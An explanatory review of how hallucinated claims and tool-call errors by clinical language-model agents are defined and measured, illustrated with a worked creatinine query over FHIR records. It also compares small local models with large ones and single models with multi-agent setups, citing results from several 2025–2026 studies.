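# Hallucination and tool-calling accuracy in small and large language-model agents for clinical question answering

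## How agents answer clinical questions and how their errors are counted

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer many medical questions from what it learned in training, but the training data do not include a patient's latest laboratory results and may not include this year's guidelines. Developers therefore connect the model to other programs, called tools, such as a search interface to the hospital's records or a drug database. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it can call tools and read the results before answering. Ardic (2026) describes clinical agents as extending conventional decision-support software with planning towards a goal, interaction with tools and adjustment to intermediate results.

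Agents make two kinds of error. They hallucinate, which means they state things that are false or unsupported, and they call tools incorrectly. The two are connected because a bad call returns the wrong record, and the model then writes a fluent answer from it. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes the loop as turning a momentary mistake into a committed action. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that most emphasised the accuracy of the final output, while fewer examined how reliably the agent chose and ran its tools.

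A hospital that wants such an agent must also choose between running a small model on its own hardware and using a large one through a provider. Whether this choice changes the number of errors depends first on what counts as an error.

### One question, followed through the loop

Suppose a doctor asks for patient 1042's highest creatinine value after starting furosemide, during the hospital stay that began on 3 March 2026. Creatinine is a waste product whose blood level rises when the kidneys work poorly. Furosemide is a drug that makes the body shed water and can strain the kidneys.

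The model receives this request and a list of the available tools. Its first output is a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and argument values. Here the tool searches prescriptions, and the values are patient 1042, furosemide, and dates from 3 March onwards. A surrounding program reads the call, runs it on the hospital's server and adds the result, a prescription that began on 5 March, to the model's input.

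The doctor's request did not include that date, but the next step requires it. The model calls a second tool, which searches laboratory results, and passes it the patient number (1042), the test (creatinine) and the start date (5 March). The tool returns three readings: 1.3 milligrams per decilitre on 5 March, 1.9 on 8 March and 1.5 on 11 March. The model writes that the highest value was 1.9, on 8 March, and the loop ends.

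The model has no direct access to the server. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) point out in *System 1 agents* that an ordinary agent writes each call token by token (a token is a word or part of one), just as it writes prose. A call can therefore contain anything that text can, including the name of a nonexistent tool or a date that nobody mentioned.

Developers divide the work between tools in different ways. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026), the agent has a retrieval tool that takes only a patient number and a type of record, and fetches everything of that type. A second tool runs Python code on those records, and a finish action delivers the answer. The agent has at most six turns. In that design, the date of 5 March would appear in the code, not in a search argument, so an evaluator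 who checked only the retrieval tool's arguments would miss a mistake in the date.

### Health records, tool specifications and retrieval

Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is the standard format and interface that programs use to query health records. HL7, which publishes the standard, builds it from modular units called resources. One type of resource describes a patient and another a hospital visit. A laboratory result is stored as an Observation, and a prescription as a MedicationRequest. Resources point to one another, so a patient's chart is a network of documents. The creatinine question is typical in that it requires several resources, one showing when the drug was started and others containing the readings.

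FHIR fixes the types of resource and the way programs request them, but hospitals can adapt the contents. Knorr and colleagues stress that two sites can record the same clinical fact in different fields or under different codes, and that staff and software fill in optional fields inconsistently. An agent that assumes an idealised version of the format will look in the wrong place.

A FHIR search specifies a resource type and some conditions. The second call above would become `Observation?patient=1042&code=2160-0&date=ge2026-03-05`. Here, 2160-0 is the code for blood creatinine in LOINC, a widely used catalogue of laboratory tests, and "ge" means on or after. An implementation guide from the NHS, the British public health service, lists patient, code and date among the search parameters for Observations.

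Mistakes in such a search often produce no error message. Under HL7's search rules, a server should reject a condition with broken syntax, such as a date in the wrong format. If the condition is well formed but contains a code the server does not recognize, the server should run the search and return an empty list. The rules state that "An empty search result is not a failure." The server should generally ignore a parameter whose name it does not recognize, so an agent that misspells the parameter name "code" may receive every Observation for the patient. An agent that uses the wrong code for creatinine receives none and may report that nobody has measured creatinine. A program can request strict handling, which turns unknown parameters into errors, but servers need not comply.

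A model learns what a tool does and how to call it from the tool's specification. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a common interface between agents and tools, requires each tool to have a unique name and a schema of its expected arguments, and allows a description in plain language. The schema lists each argument's type and marks which arguments a call must include. In *MedCTA* (2026), a benchmark for clinical tool agents, the web search tool requires a query, while the number of results is optional. Specifications also include conventions that a model can miss. The image tools in *MIRA* (2026), a diagnostic agent, measure positions on a grid from 0 to 999 regardless of image size, so a position given in pixels could pass every format check and still point to the wrong part of a scan.

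Retrieval means fetching text or data from outside the model and adding it to the model's input. The source may be a patient's record, guidelines or medical literature. An answer based on retrieved text is easier to check but not necessarily right, because the text may be outdated or irrelevant, or the model may misread it. Fan and colleagues therefore insist that retrieval alone does not ensure factual accuracy.

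### False and unsupported statements

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines medical hallucination broadly, as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. In one example, a model recommends "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist. In another, a model prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. Such errors are hard to spot without expert knowledge because models present them in correct clinical vocabulary and with apparently coherent reasoning.

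"Misleading" is difficult to count, so a narrower unit is the hallucinated claim, a statement in the output that the reference contradicts or does not support. The reference may be the patient's record, an expert's model explanation or the medical literature. The choice of reference determines whether the claim is judged on factuality, which is agreement with established medical knowledge, or on faithfulness, which is agreement with the material the model received. Penmerol fails on factuality, while the amoxicillin prescription fails on faithfulness because the drug treats many infections and only the notes rule it out for this patient. A model that copies a wrong dose from a discharge letter is faithful to the letter but factually wrong.

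Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, follow an earlier survey of hallucination in dividing factuality and faithfulness errors further. Among factuality errors, a contradiction is a claim that a reference can refute, such as that metformin is the first-line treatment for type 1 diabetes. A fabrication is a claim that no reference can support or refute, such as that a sign occurs in "roughly 12%" of cases. Among faithfulness errors, a contextual inconsistency is a claim that the supplied record contradicts or omits. A logical inconsistency is a conflict within the answer that can be found without an outside reference, as when one sentence calls the patient's kidney function normal and another adjusts the dose for kidney impairment.

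A fabrication in this sense may still be true. The 12% could be correct but missing from every source the evaluators searched. Jang and colleagues therefore treat their fabrication rate as an upper bound and trust it less than the contradiction rate.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Most answers of several sentences contain both true and false statements. The usual way to score them comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which evaluated biographies written by language models. It breaks each text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports. Judging whole sentences would be less precise, because ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 pieces of information each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

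Jang and colleagues adapted the method to clinical reasoning. An LLM judge, which is a language model used to grade another model's output, first splits a model's explanation into claims that each make sense alone, replacing pronouns with names, keeping negations and removing near-duplicates. For exam questions, the judge then compares each claim with the case, the answer options and a human expert's explanation. If these don't settle the claim, a keyword search retrieves 20 passages from a collection of 346,691 textbook and reference passages, and the judge uses them to check the claim again. The judge's own mistakes can occur at either step and affect the result.

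The labels then yield the claim rate, the share of the claims in one output that are hallucinated, averaged over outputs. With N outputs, of which output i contains nᵢ claims and hᵢ hallucinated ones:

claim rate = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ / nᵢ)

The claim rate is the mean of each output's percentage of bad claims, which can differ considerably from the percentage across all claims pooled together. If one output has one bad claim out of two and another has one out of ten, the claim rate is the mean of 50% and 10%, or 30%. Pooling the twelve claims would give 17%. Averaging over outputs gives every answer equal weight, whatever its length, which suits a setting in which each output goes to a different patient's doctor.

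Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their score, all of which are harder to defend in medicine. They assume that whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, but two physicians can disagree about whether a note implies a diagnosis. They assume that the source does not contradict itself, but charts and guidelines often do. They also weight every fact equally, so a tenfold overdose counts as much as the wrong name for a ward.

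The method also measures precision but not recall. It checks what a text contains, not what it leaves out, and no weighting would fix that. A model can therefore lower its claim rate by writing less. For example, if an answer never mentions the patient's allergy, the method counts no error for the omission.

When evaluators count hallucinated claims, they can include only claims that the reference contradicts, or also those it neither supports nor contradicts. Jang and colleagues count both kinds when they score factuality, but report only contradictions when they measure agreement with the patient's record.

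### Errors in tool calls

Errors in tool calls are easier to define because the tools have a specification and a well-made test question has a correct call. The table shows how the seven types might occur in the creatinine question.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent searches the list of diagnoses for a laboratory value. |
| Invalid format | The call contains an argument that the specification does not list, or gives the date as "early March". |
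| Wrong argument | The agent enters 3 March, the day of admission, where the start of the drug belongs. |
| Invented value | The agent enters 1 March, a date that comes from neither the request, the record nor the tool's specification. |
| Needless call | The agent searches the literature for a number that it has already found in the record. |
| Missing call | The agent answers without opening the record. |
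| Failure to decline | The doctor asks for a measurement from a scan, no tool can read scans, and the agent calls the laboratory search anyway. |

An invalid format is often the least dangerous of these errors, since a server that checks its input will reject the call and the agent can try again. A wrong or invented date that is correctly formatted passes the same check, so the search runs, the result looks normal, and every later step builds on it.

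Whether a wrong value counts as invented depends on where it came from. Tzanis and Klontzas count a value as grounded if it matches the correct value, appears anywhere in the request or occurs in the tool's schema, and as invented otherwise. As they note, this test undercounts invented values. If a request mentions 50 training rounds and an agent enters 50 as the size of an image, the number is wrong but counts as grounded. In a loop with several steps, the evaluator must also accept values from earlier results. Otherwise, a correct date taken from an earlier result, such as 5 March, would count as invented.

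A fair test of an agent has to include requests it should not carry out. Tzanis and Klontzas wrote three kinds of requests for their collection of imaging and biomedical tools. Complete requests state everything a tool call needs. Out-of-scope requests ask for something no tool can do, so the agent should decline. Underspecified requests leave out a required value. For these, the agent should pick the right tool, fill in the values it has and leave the missing one for the user. If the agent fills in a plausible guess instead, the call will run without raising an error.

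### The measures

Four ratios summarise a set of test questions:

tool-selection accuracy = (requests with the right tool called + requests with rightly no call) / all requests

argument accuracy = required values filled correctly / all required values

invented-value rate = calls with at least one invented value / all calls made

answer accuracy = questions with the right final answer / all questions

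When a question takes several steps, each step that requires a call counts as one request in the first ratio. The second ratio depends on the first. Tzanis and Klontzas, for example, credit a value only if it is in a call to the right tool, so if the agent chooses the wrong tool, none of the values in that call are credited. In the third ratio, a call with ten invented values counts the same as a call with one.

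Tool-selection accuracy combines two opposite errors, calling a tool when the agent shouldn't and failing to call one when it should. Evaluators who want to see both errors also report the share of out-of-scope requests that the agent declined and the share of complete requests for which it made no tool call. Both are needed because an agent that never called a tool would decline every out-of-scope request.

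### One run, scored

The question about patient 1042 requires two tool calls, each with three required values. A less careful agent might call the prescription search correctly and learn that furosemide began on 5 March. It might then correctly choose the laboratory search and enter the right patient and code, but give 1 March as the earliest date. That date does not appear in the request, the record or the specification. The search would then cover a longer period and return four readings instead of three. The extra reading is 1.1, from a clinic visit on 2 March.

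The agent answers that the highest creatinine after the start of furosemide was 1.9, on 8 March; that furosemide began on 5 March, when creatinine was 1.1; and that the patient takes the drug for heart failure. A judge would split this into five claims:

1. The highest creatinine after the start of furosemide was 1.9.
2. That reading dates from 8 March.
3. Furosemide began on 5 March.
4. Creatinine was 1.1 on the day furosemide began.
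5. The patient takes furosemide for heart failure.

The record supports the first three claims. It contradicts the fourth, since the reading on 5 March was 1.3. The fifth is unsupported because the record gives no reason for the prescription. Heart failure is a common reason, though, so the guess may well be correct.

| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-selection accuracy | 2 of 2 calls | 100% |
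| Argument accuracy | 5 of 6 values | 83% |
| Invented-value rate | 1 of 2 calls | 50% |
| Claim rate | 2 of 5 claims | 40% |
| Answer accuracy | 1 of 1 question | 100% |

All five figures describe the same run. The single bad date lowers argument accuracy and raises the invented-value rate. It also led to the fourth claim, because it made the list of readings too long and the agent mistook the oldest reading for the one from the first day of treatment. The fifth claim is unrelated to the tools. An evaluator who counted only contradictions would report a claim rate of 20%.

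The final answer is right by luck. If the clinic reading on 2 March had been 2.4, the same invented date could have produced a wrong maximum. Evaluations that record only the final answer would score this run the same as a sound one. Such evaluations are the norm. Fan and colleagues cite a systematic review of 519 studies of language models in health care, of which 95.4% used accuracy as the primary dimension of evaluation. The difference matters in practice because a doctor who reads that creatinine rose from 1.1 to 1.9 will judge the drug's effect on the kidneys more harshly than one who reads that it rose from 1.3.

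### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can answer a question correctly on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k comes from research on programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from many attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents, introduced pass^k for work in which an agent must be consistent.

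Evaluators estimate both from the same data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formulas for a task with n attempts and c successes, where k is at most n and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent answers a question correctly in three of five attempts. The five attempts form ten possible pairs. Nine pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 90%. Three contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. For k = 1, both measures equal the plain success rate of 60%. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

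The formulas hold only if earlier attempts do not change the conditions for later ones. Reading a record does not change them, but if an attempt writes an order into the record, the evaluator has to restore the record before the next attempt.

The measures can differ widely in practice. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks outside medicine, reports three attempts by GLM-5.3-Flash at each of 48 tasks. The model succeeded at least once on 54% of the tasks and all three times on 31%. On a hospital ward, pass^k is usually the more relevant figure, because nobody there runs an agent several times and picks the best answer, and a doctor who could recognise the best answer would have little need for the agent. Consistency is also hard to achieve. If an agent answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight correct answers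 in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

### What "size" means

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and the model uses to produce each token. A small model has up to about 35 billion parameters in total and can run on one or a few local graphics processors. A large model is either a provider's flagship or an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) above that limit. The limit is a convention based on what ordinary hardware can hold.

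A model's total parameter count does not always show how much computation it needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, large parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Only some of the parameters are therefore active for any one token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models in the work of Tzanis and Klontzas, has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active per token, as the "35B" and "A3B" in its name indicate. It computes roughly as fast as a 3-billion-parameter model, but all 35 billion parameters must be in memory because the next token may need different experts. A hospital therefore needs both counts to judge what hardware the model requires and how fast it will run.

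Memory also depends on quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model of 35 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter and about 17.5 at four bits. Tzanis and Klontzas ran all their models on a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes. One of these models had 27 billion parameters, which alone would have needed 54 gigabytes at 16 bits. Jang and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, a model of about 32 billion parameters, at 16 bits on two processors with 80 gigabytes each. Rounding the parameters can change a model's output, so a model's name without its precision does not fully identify what an evaluator tested. The request, the tool specifications and the returned records also take up memory while the agent works, and these can be long for an agent with many tools.

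Providers of proprietary models often do not publish parameter counts. For example, OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5.4-mini, which Jang and colleagues accessed through its API. The model is not a flagship, but "mini" describes its place in the product range rather than a specific number of parameters. Comparing such a model with a 3-billion-parameter one cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training data and training methods.

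### Why hospitals want small models

Privacy is the main reason to run a model locally, because patient data can then stay inside the institution. When a model runs at a provider, every request leaves the institution along with the patient data in it, and Tzanis and Klontzas note that this conflicts with data protection rules and institutional policy. An agent exposes more data than a simple chatbot because the records its tools return also go to the model. Contracts can reduce the exposure, but the text still leaves the institution. Jang and colleagues, for example, sent clinical text to OpenAI under an agreement that the company would retain none of it.

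Cost and independence also matter. Providers usually charge by the amount of text sent and received, and an agent may resend its growing history at each step of the loop. A hospital that owns its hardware pays for the machine, electricity and staff, which favours local models where use is heavy and steady. A local model also keeps working when the internet connection fails, if the record server is on site, and it does not change until the hospital replaces it.

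Despite these advantages, small models may make more mistakes. Knorr and colleagues write that open-weight models typically do worse than proprietary ones on realistic tasks with health records unless developers train them specially for such tasks.

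## False and unsupported claims in the reasoning of four models

Doctors who get an answer from a model usually read its reasons too, and may act on them, so Jang and colleagues counted hallucinated claims in the stated reasoning of four models. The smallest, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, has 3 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion; both can run on local hardware. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash is a large open-weight model, and GPT-5.4-mini is a proprietary model of undisclosed size. None could call tools in these tests, so the results concern the last step of an agent's loop, when the model writes an answer from the material it already has.

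### Three tasks and four ways of answering

Each model completed 200 items from each of three tasks. MedExpQA consists of medical exam questions, each with a clinical case, answer options and a human expert's explanation of the correct option. The model sees the case and the options but not the explanation. The judge checks the model's reasoning for contradictions and fabrications.

In EHRNoteQA, the model receives one patient's discharge notes and answers multiple-choice questions about them. In the third task, Hallucinations-MIMIC-DI, the model checks a discharge summary against a doctor's account of the hospital stay. It flags every statement in the summary that the account does not support and gives its reasons. Clinicians wrote half of the 200 summaries, and language models wrote the other half. In both tasks, the judge uses the supplied record as the reference and looks for contextual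 and logical inconsistencies.

Each model answered every item in four ways. In the simplest, one model answers alone. The other three are multi-agent systems, in which several copies of the same model get different instructions and read one another's text. (Jang and colleagues call the copies agents, although they have no tools.)

- In the panel, three copies play a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a fact-checker. A fourth, the moderator, keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
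- In the debate, three copies exchange answers over two rounds before another copy writes the final one.
- In the hierarchy, three copies propose answers, three more write improved versions after reading all the proposals, and a seventh combines these.

The aggregator, the copy that writes the final answer, receives the original question and the other copies' text. The judge scores only the aggregator's reasoning.

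### How well the judge agrees with people

The judge was Gemma-4-31B-it, a small model with 31 billion parameters. To check it, two authors labelled 150 claims from the exam task, 100 claims from the record tasks and 100 pairs of claims that might conflict. They did not see the judge's labels or know which model had written the text. They agreed with each other on 64% of the exam claims, 64% of the record claims and 72% of the pairs.

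Some of that agreement is due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between the two annotators, kappa was 0.41 for the exam claims, 0.44 for the record claims and 0.41 for the pairs. The judge's average kappa with the annotators was 0.55, 0.49 and 0.44. The judge agreed with the annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other, which supports using it, but their disagreement suggests that the category is hard to apply consistently. If two careful readers disagree about more than a third of the claims, a difference of one or two percentage points between models means little.

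For exam claims, the check also left out the search of textbook passages, which decides what counts as a fabrication. It covered only the earlier comparison with the case and the expert's explanation. The result of the search depends heavily on which passages are used. In a pilot with 336 open claims, the collection that Jang and colleagues used settled 68%, while the passages supplied with MedExpQA settled 42%. With the MedExpQA passages, more claims in the same answers would have counted as fabrications.

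### Each model on its own

The table gives the claim rates for the models answering alone. The last column covers both record tasks and counts only claims that contradict the record.

| Model | Exam: contradictions | Exam: fabrications | Exam: claim rate | Records: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0% | 15.8% | 29.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 23.3% | 6.4% |
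| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% | 14.7% | 20.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% | 11.0% | 15.3% | 7.3% |

On the exam, Llama-3.2-3B's rate of false and unsupported claims was nearly twice that of GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the differences between models come from contradictions, which are claims that a reference can refute. DeepSeek's contradiction rate was 8.4 percentage points lower than Llama-3.2-3B's, but its fabrication rate was only 1.1 points lower. The contradiction rate is also more reliable than the fabrication rate, so it is the better measure for comparing models. Llama-3.2-3B's contradiction rate was more than three times that of GPT-5.4-mini.

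The models ranked differently on the record tasks. Llama-3.2-3B contradicted the record in about one claim in five, while the other three models were within 2.3 points of one another, with Qwen3-32B slightly better than GPT-5.4-mini. This result may be more relevant to a hospital, because an agent that has retrieved the right notes similarly has the record it needs. It suggests that a model with 32 billion parameters, unlike one with 3 billion, can stay about as close to a supplied record as much larger models.

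Logical inconsistencies were rare. On EHRNoteQA, between 0.5% and 1.5% of claims conflicted with another claim in the same answer, and Llama-3.2-3B again had the highest rate. A model that considers a diagnosis and then rejects it can add to this count without making a mistake.

### Accuracy and hallucination

Models with higher task scores hallucinated less. The correlation between task score and hallucination rate was −0.82 on MedExpQA, −0.97 on EHRNoteQA and −0.89 on the checking task, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But with only four models, one very weak model can produce much of the correlation, and Llama-3.2-3B scored far below the rest. The pattern also failed near the top of the ranking, where DeepSeek beat GPT-5.4-mini on both multiple-choice tasks but hallucinated more on the exam. DeepSeek answered 87.5% of the exam questions correctly, but about a fifth of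 the claims in its reasoning were false or unsupported.

Within a single model, accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning had no consistent relationship. When Jang and colleagues compared each model's four ways of answering, the correlation ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. Replacing a weak model with a stronger one would probably improve both accuracy and reasoning. But a developer who keeps the same model and changes the system around it can raise accuracy without making the reasoning more reliable, so the two need to be measured separately.

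### Why more copies helped only one model

Multi-agent systems are meant to let agents catch one another's errors. They improved task scores somewhat, beating the single model in 23 of 36 comparisons (three systems, four models and three tasks). A multi-agent system also had the best result on each task.

Hallucination did not change consistently across the models. In 24 of the 36 comparisons, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Among the other 12, all four decreases were in GPT-5.4-mini, and the eight increases were in DeepSeek, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B. At the 95% level, chance alone would produce about two apparent changes in 36 comparisons, so some of the 12 may be spurious, but chance is a poor explanation for all four decreases occurring in one model. On the exam, the panel lowered GPT-5.4-mini's rate of false and unsupported claims from 15.3% to 13.1%. The debate raised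 Llama-3.2-3B's rate from 29.7% to 35.1%.

On the exam, DeepSeek's panel made fewer contradictions than the single model (4.9% against 5.6%) but more fabrications (17.4% against 14.7%). A single total can miss opposite effects like these.

Copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge. If two of three panel members make the same false claim, the moderator's rule will keep it. Adding more copies should not help much, and it didn't when Jang and colleagues repeated the exam and EHRNoteQA with seven copies instead of three, for the strongest and the weakest model. Only one of the 12 changes was distinguishable from zero.

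Changing which model wrote the final answer had a much larger effect. The team gave the saved drafts from the hierarchy to a different aggregator. The table shows the resulting share of exam claims that a reference contradicted.

| Drafts by | Final answer by GPT-5.4-mini | Final answer by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Final answer by Qwen3-32B | Final answer by Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
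| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 6.0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

When GPT-5.4-mini aggregated drafts by Llama-3.2-3B, the contradiction rate fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. But GPT-5.4-mini alone had reached 4.2%, so the drafts did not lower the rate further. Llama-3.2-3B also made few errors when the roles were reversed, probably because it could repeat what it read in GPT-5.4-mini's drafts.

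Qwen3-32B was less able than GPT-5.4-mini to repair bad drafts. On the checking task, 9.6% of Qwen3-32B's claims contradicted the record when it worked from its own drafts, and 32.0% did when it worked from Llama-3.2-3B's. With the same Llama drafts, GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 12.5%. A hospital that wants to save computation by using a very small local model for reading and a medium-sized one for writing should therefore test the two together. Using a provider's model for either step would help, but would require giving it access to the clinical text.

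### Showing a model its own errors

In every multi-agent system, at least one copy of the model has to revise text that another copy wrote. Jang and colleagues suspected that collaboration helps a model only if it revises well, and tested this. When the judge had flagged statements in a single model's reasoning, the same model answered the item again with those statements added to the prompt. For exam questions, the prompt also included the passage that contradicted the claim, or a note that no support had been found. The model did not see the full explanation, which would have given away the answer.

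GPT-5.4-mini benefited most from the feedback. Its contradiction rate on the exam fell from 4.2% to 2.0%, its fabrications fell by a third, and its contradictions of the record fell by 22%. For DeepSeek, all three fell by 16% to 31%. For Qwen3-32B, only the exam contradiction rate fell measurably, from 9.0% to 7.2%. Llama-3.2-3B showed no measurable reduction in any of the three.

When prompted, the smallest model removed most of the logical conflicts it was shown, but it also introduced new ones. In answers it was revising for other reasons, it added 0.16 conflicting pairs per item, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other models. On EHRNoteQA, the total rose from 17 pairs to 25.

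The design somewhat favours improvement because only flagged answers got a second attempt, and an answer that looked bad partly through bad luck will tend to look better the next time. This makes the gains of the two stronger models look a little larger than they are, and it makes Llama-3.2-3B's failure to improve more notable.

The four models rank in the same order by how much they gained from feedback as by how much they gained from collaboration. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show that poor revision causes the harm. In a debate, a model also has to find the errors, which the judge did for it in this test. DeepSeek acted on corrections but still fabricated more when it worked in a panel.

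### When the copies agree

A hospital might accept unreliable reasoning from a multi-agent system if the system showed when to distrust it, for instance through disagreement among its agents. Nguyen Van, Kieu Thi Thu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Three copies of the same model, each acting as a different specialist, answered an exam question separately, then read a short report on all three analyses and voted again.

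Agreement among the copies helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones before the consultation, but much less afterwards. Before it, a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement than a randomly chosen right one 62% to 69% of the time, counting ties as half. After it, the figure was 54% to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Copies that disagreed with the majority tended to switch to its answer. When only one copy had the correct answer and the rest agreed on a wrong one, that copy switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. Agreement became less informative in all three models, including the 70-billion-parameter one, so using a larger model does not prevent the problem.

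A simpler method was often more accurate and took fewer model calls. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Qwen3-32B reached 83.3% accuracy with the consultation, which took nine model calls, and 86.3% with the most common of five independent answers.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) may help explain why a second look removes so few errors. The study used an LLM judge to audit each step of 14,400 runs of six medical multi-agent systems. In 98.4% of runs, copies repeated earlier opinions when they should have gone back to the evidence. In 16.6% of runs, at least one copy stated a finding that was not in the case text or image. These false findings usually arose when a copy first read the case, and often remained afterwards. In one run, a copy chose the right answer about a pathology image but described a surgical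 clamp that was not there. The other copies accepted this detail, and all the copies ended on the wrong answer. The LLM judge was somewhat stricter than the physicians who checked it, so the true rates may be lower.

### What four models can show about size

Two of the four models that Jang and colleagues tested cannot be clearly ranked by size, so the results should not be read as a simple scale on which bigger is better. OpenAI has not published a parameter count for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its model has 552 billion parameters in the main network and 196 billion in a separate memory called Engram. The model uses 8 billion of these per token while reading and 16 billion while writing. It has more than 20 times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B in total but uses at most half as many per token, since Qwen3-32B uses all its parameters every time. Jang and colleagues needed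 four Nvidia H200 data-centre processors to run DeepSeek's model, even with Engram moved to ordinary memory.

That leaves two models whose sizes can be compared, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The larger had lower rates on every measure in the table, but the two models come from different companies, and the smaller, Llama-3.2-3B, is the oldest of the four. The gap could reflect better training data as much as the number of parameters.

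Nguyen Van and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of size, because two of their models belong to the same family. With five independent answers per question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.5% on the English exam questions and Llama-3.3-70B scored 91.7%. On Vietnamese questions they scored 49.7% and 69.3%. Size probably accounts for much of the difference, although the 70-billion-parameter model is also a later release. Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters as the larger Llama but did at least as well in Vietnamese, scoring 71.9%. This shows that a difference in training can make up for a twofold difference in size. These scores measure accuracy and don't directly measure hallucination.

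### Medical models against general ones

The same difficulty affects an older, widely repeated result. Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks and found that general-purpose models were more often free of hallucination than medical models, with medians of 76.6% and 51.3%. This seems to imply that medical training makes hallucination worse.

Hallucination had a different meaning in that work. The first version of the study, from March 2025, used the Med-HALT benchmark. Some of its questions test whether a model can recognise that none of the options is right or that a question is nonsense, and others require it to recall a paper's title from its identifier. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost a quarter of a point. A hallucination was thus closer to a wrong answer than to a false claim in the reasoning, so a median of 76.6% free of hallucination does not correspond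 to a 23.4% rate of false claims.

The comparison was also uneven, because the two groups of models differed in size and age as well as medical tuning. The medical models in the first version included MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, which have 13 billion parameters and build on early Llama models. They were compared with the leading general models of the time, such as o1-preview, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1.

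Other studies have held size roughly constant, and the gap remains. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports how often four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters hallucinated on medical questions:

| Model | Built on | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B (medical) | Llama | 57.3% |
| Meditron-7B (medical) | Llama 2 | 55.7% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | Mistral | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | Llama 3.1 | 20.8% |

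Size cannot explain these differences, but the age of the underlying model might. Among the three Llama-based models, those built on later generations of Llama do better, and the only general model is also the newest. On the licensing exam questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B hallucinated about 74% and 75% of the time. Random guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so these two models may have barely been able to do the task.

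The results are similar for models that read images. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compared a general model with a medical model of the same size, once at 7 billion parameters and once at 4 billion. The general model did better in both pairs on all five types of image. In *MedVH*, another benchmark of image-reading models, the medical models hallucinated more than the general ones, even though they scored better on standard medical tasks. Training on a small set of medical images may teach a model to name diseases but also to name one when the image shows none.

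Isolating the effect of medical tuning requires comparing a tuned model with the model it was built from. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) compares MedGemma, a medical model from Google, with Gemma 3, the general model it builds on. MedGemma hallucinated less in every category of error. Across all 15 models, the medically tuned ones hallucinated on 64% of the prompts and the general ones on 67%. These rates are high because, according to the published version, the prompts had always made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate.

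The quality of the underlying model is the most likely explanation for the gap in the work of Kim and colleagues. These results make it unlikely that size alone explains the gap, and they don't show that medical tuning is harmful in itself. Most medical models start from a general model that is already a generation old when they appear, and the tuning does not make up for that. A hospital choosing a local model should compare a medical model with the newest general one of the same size.

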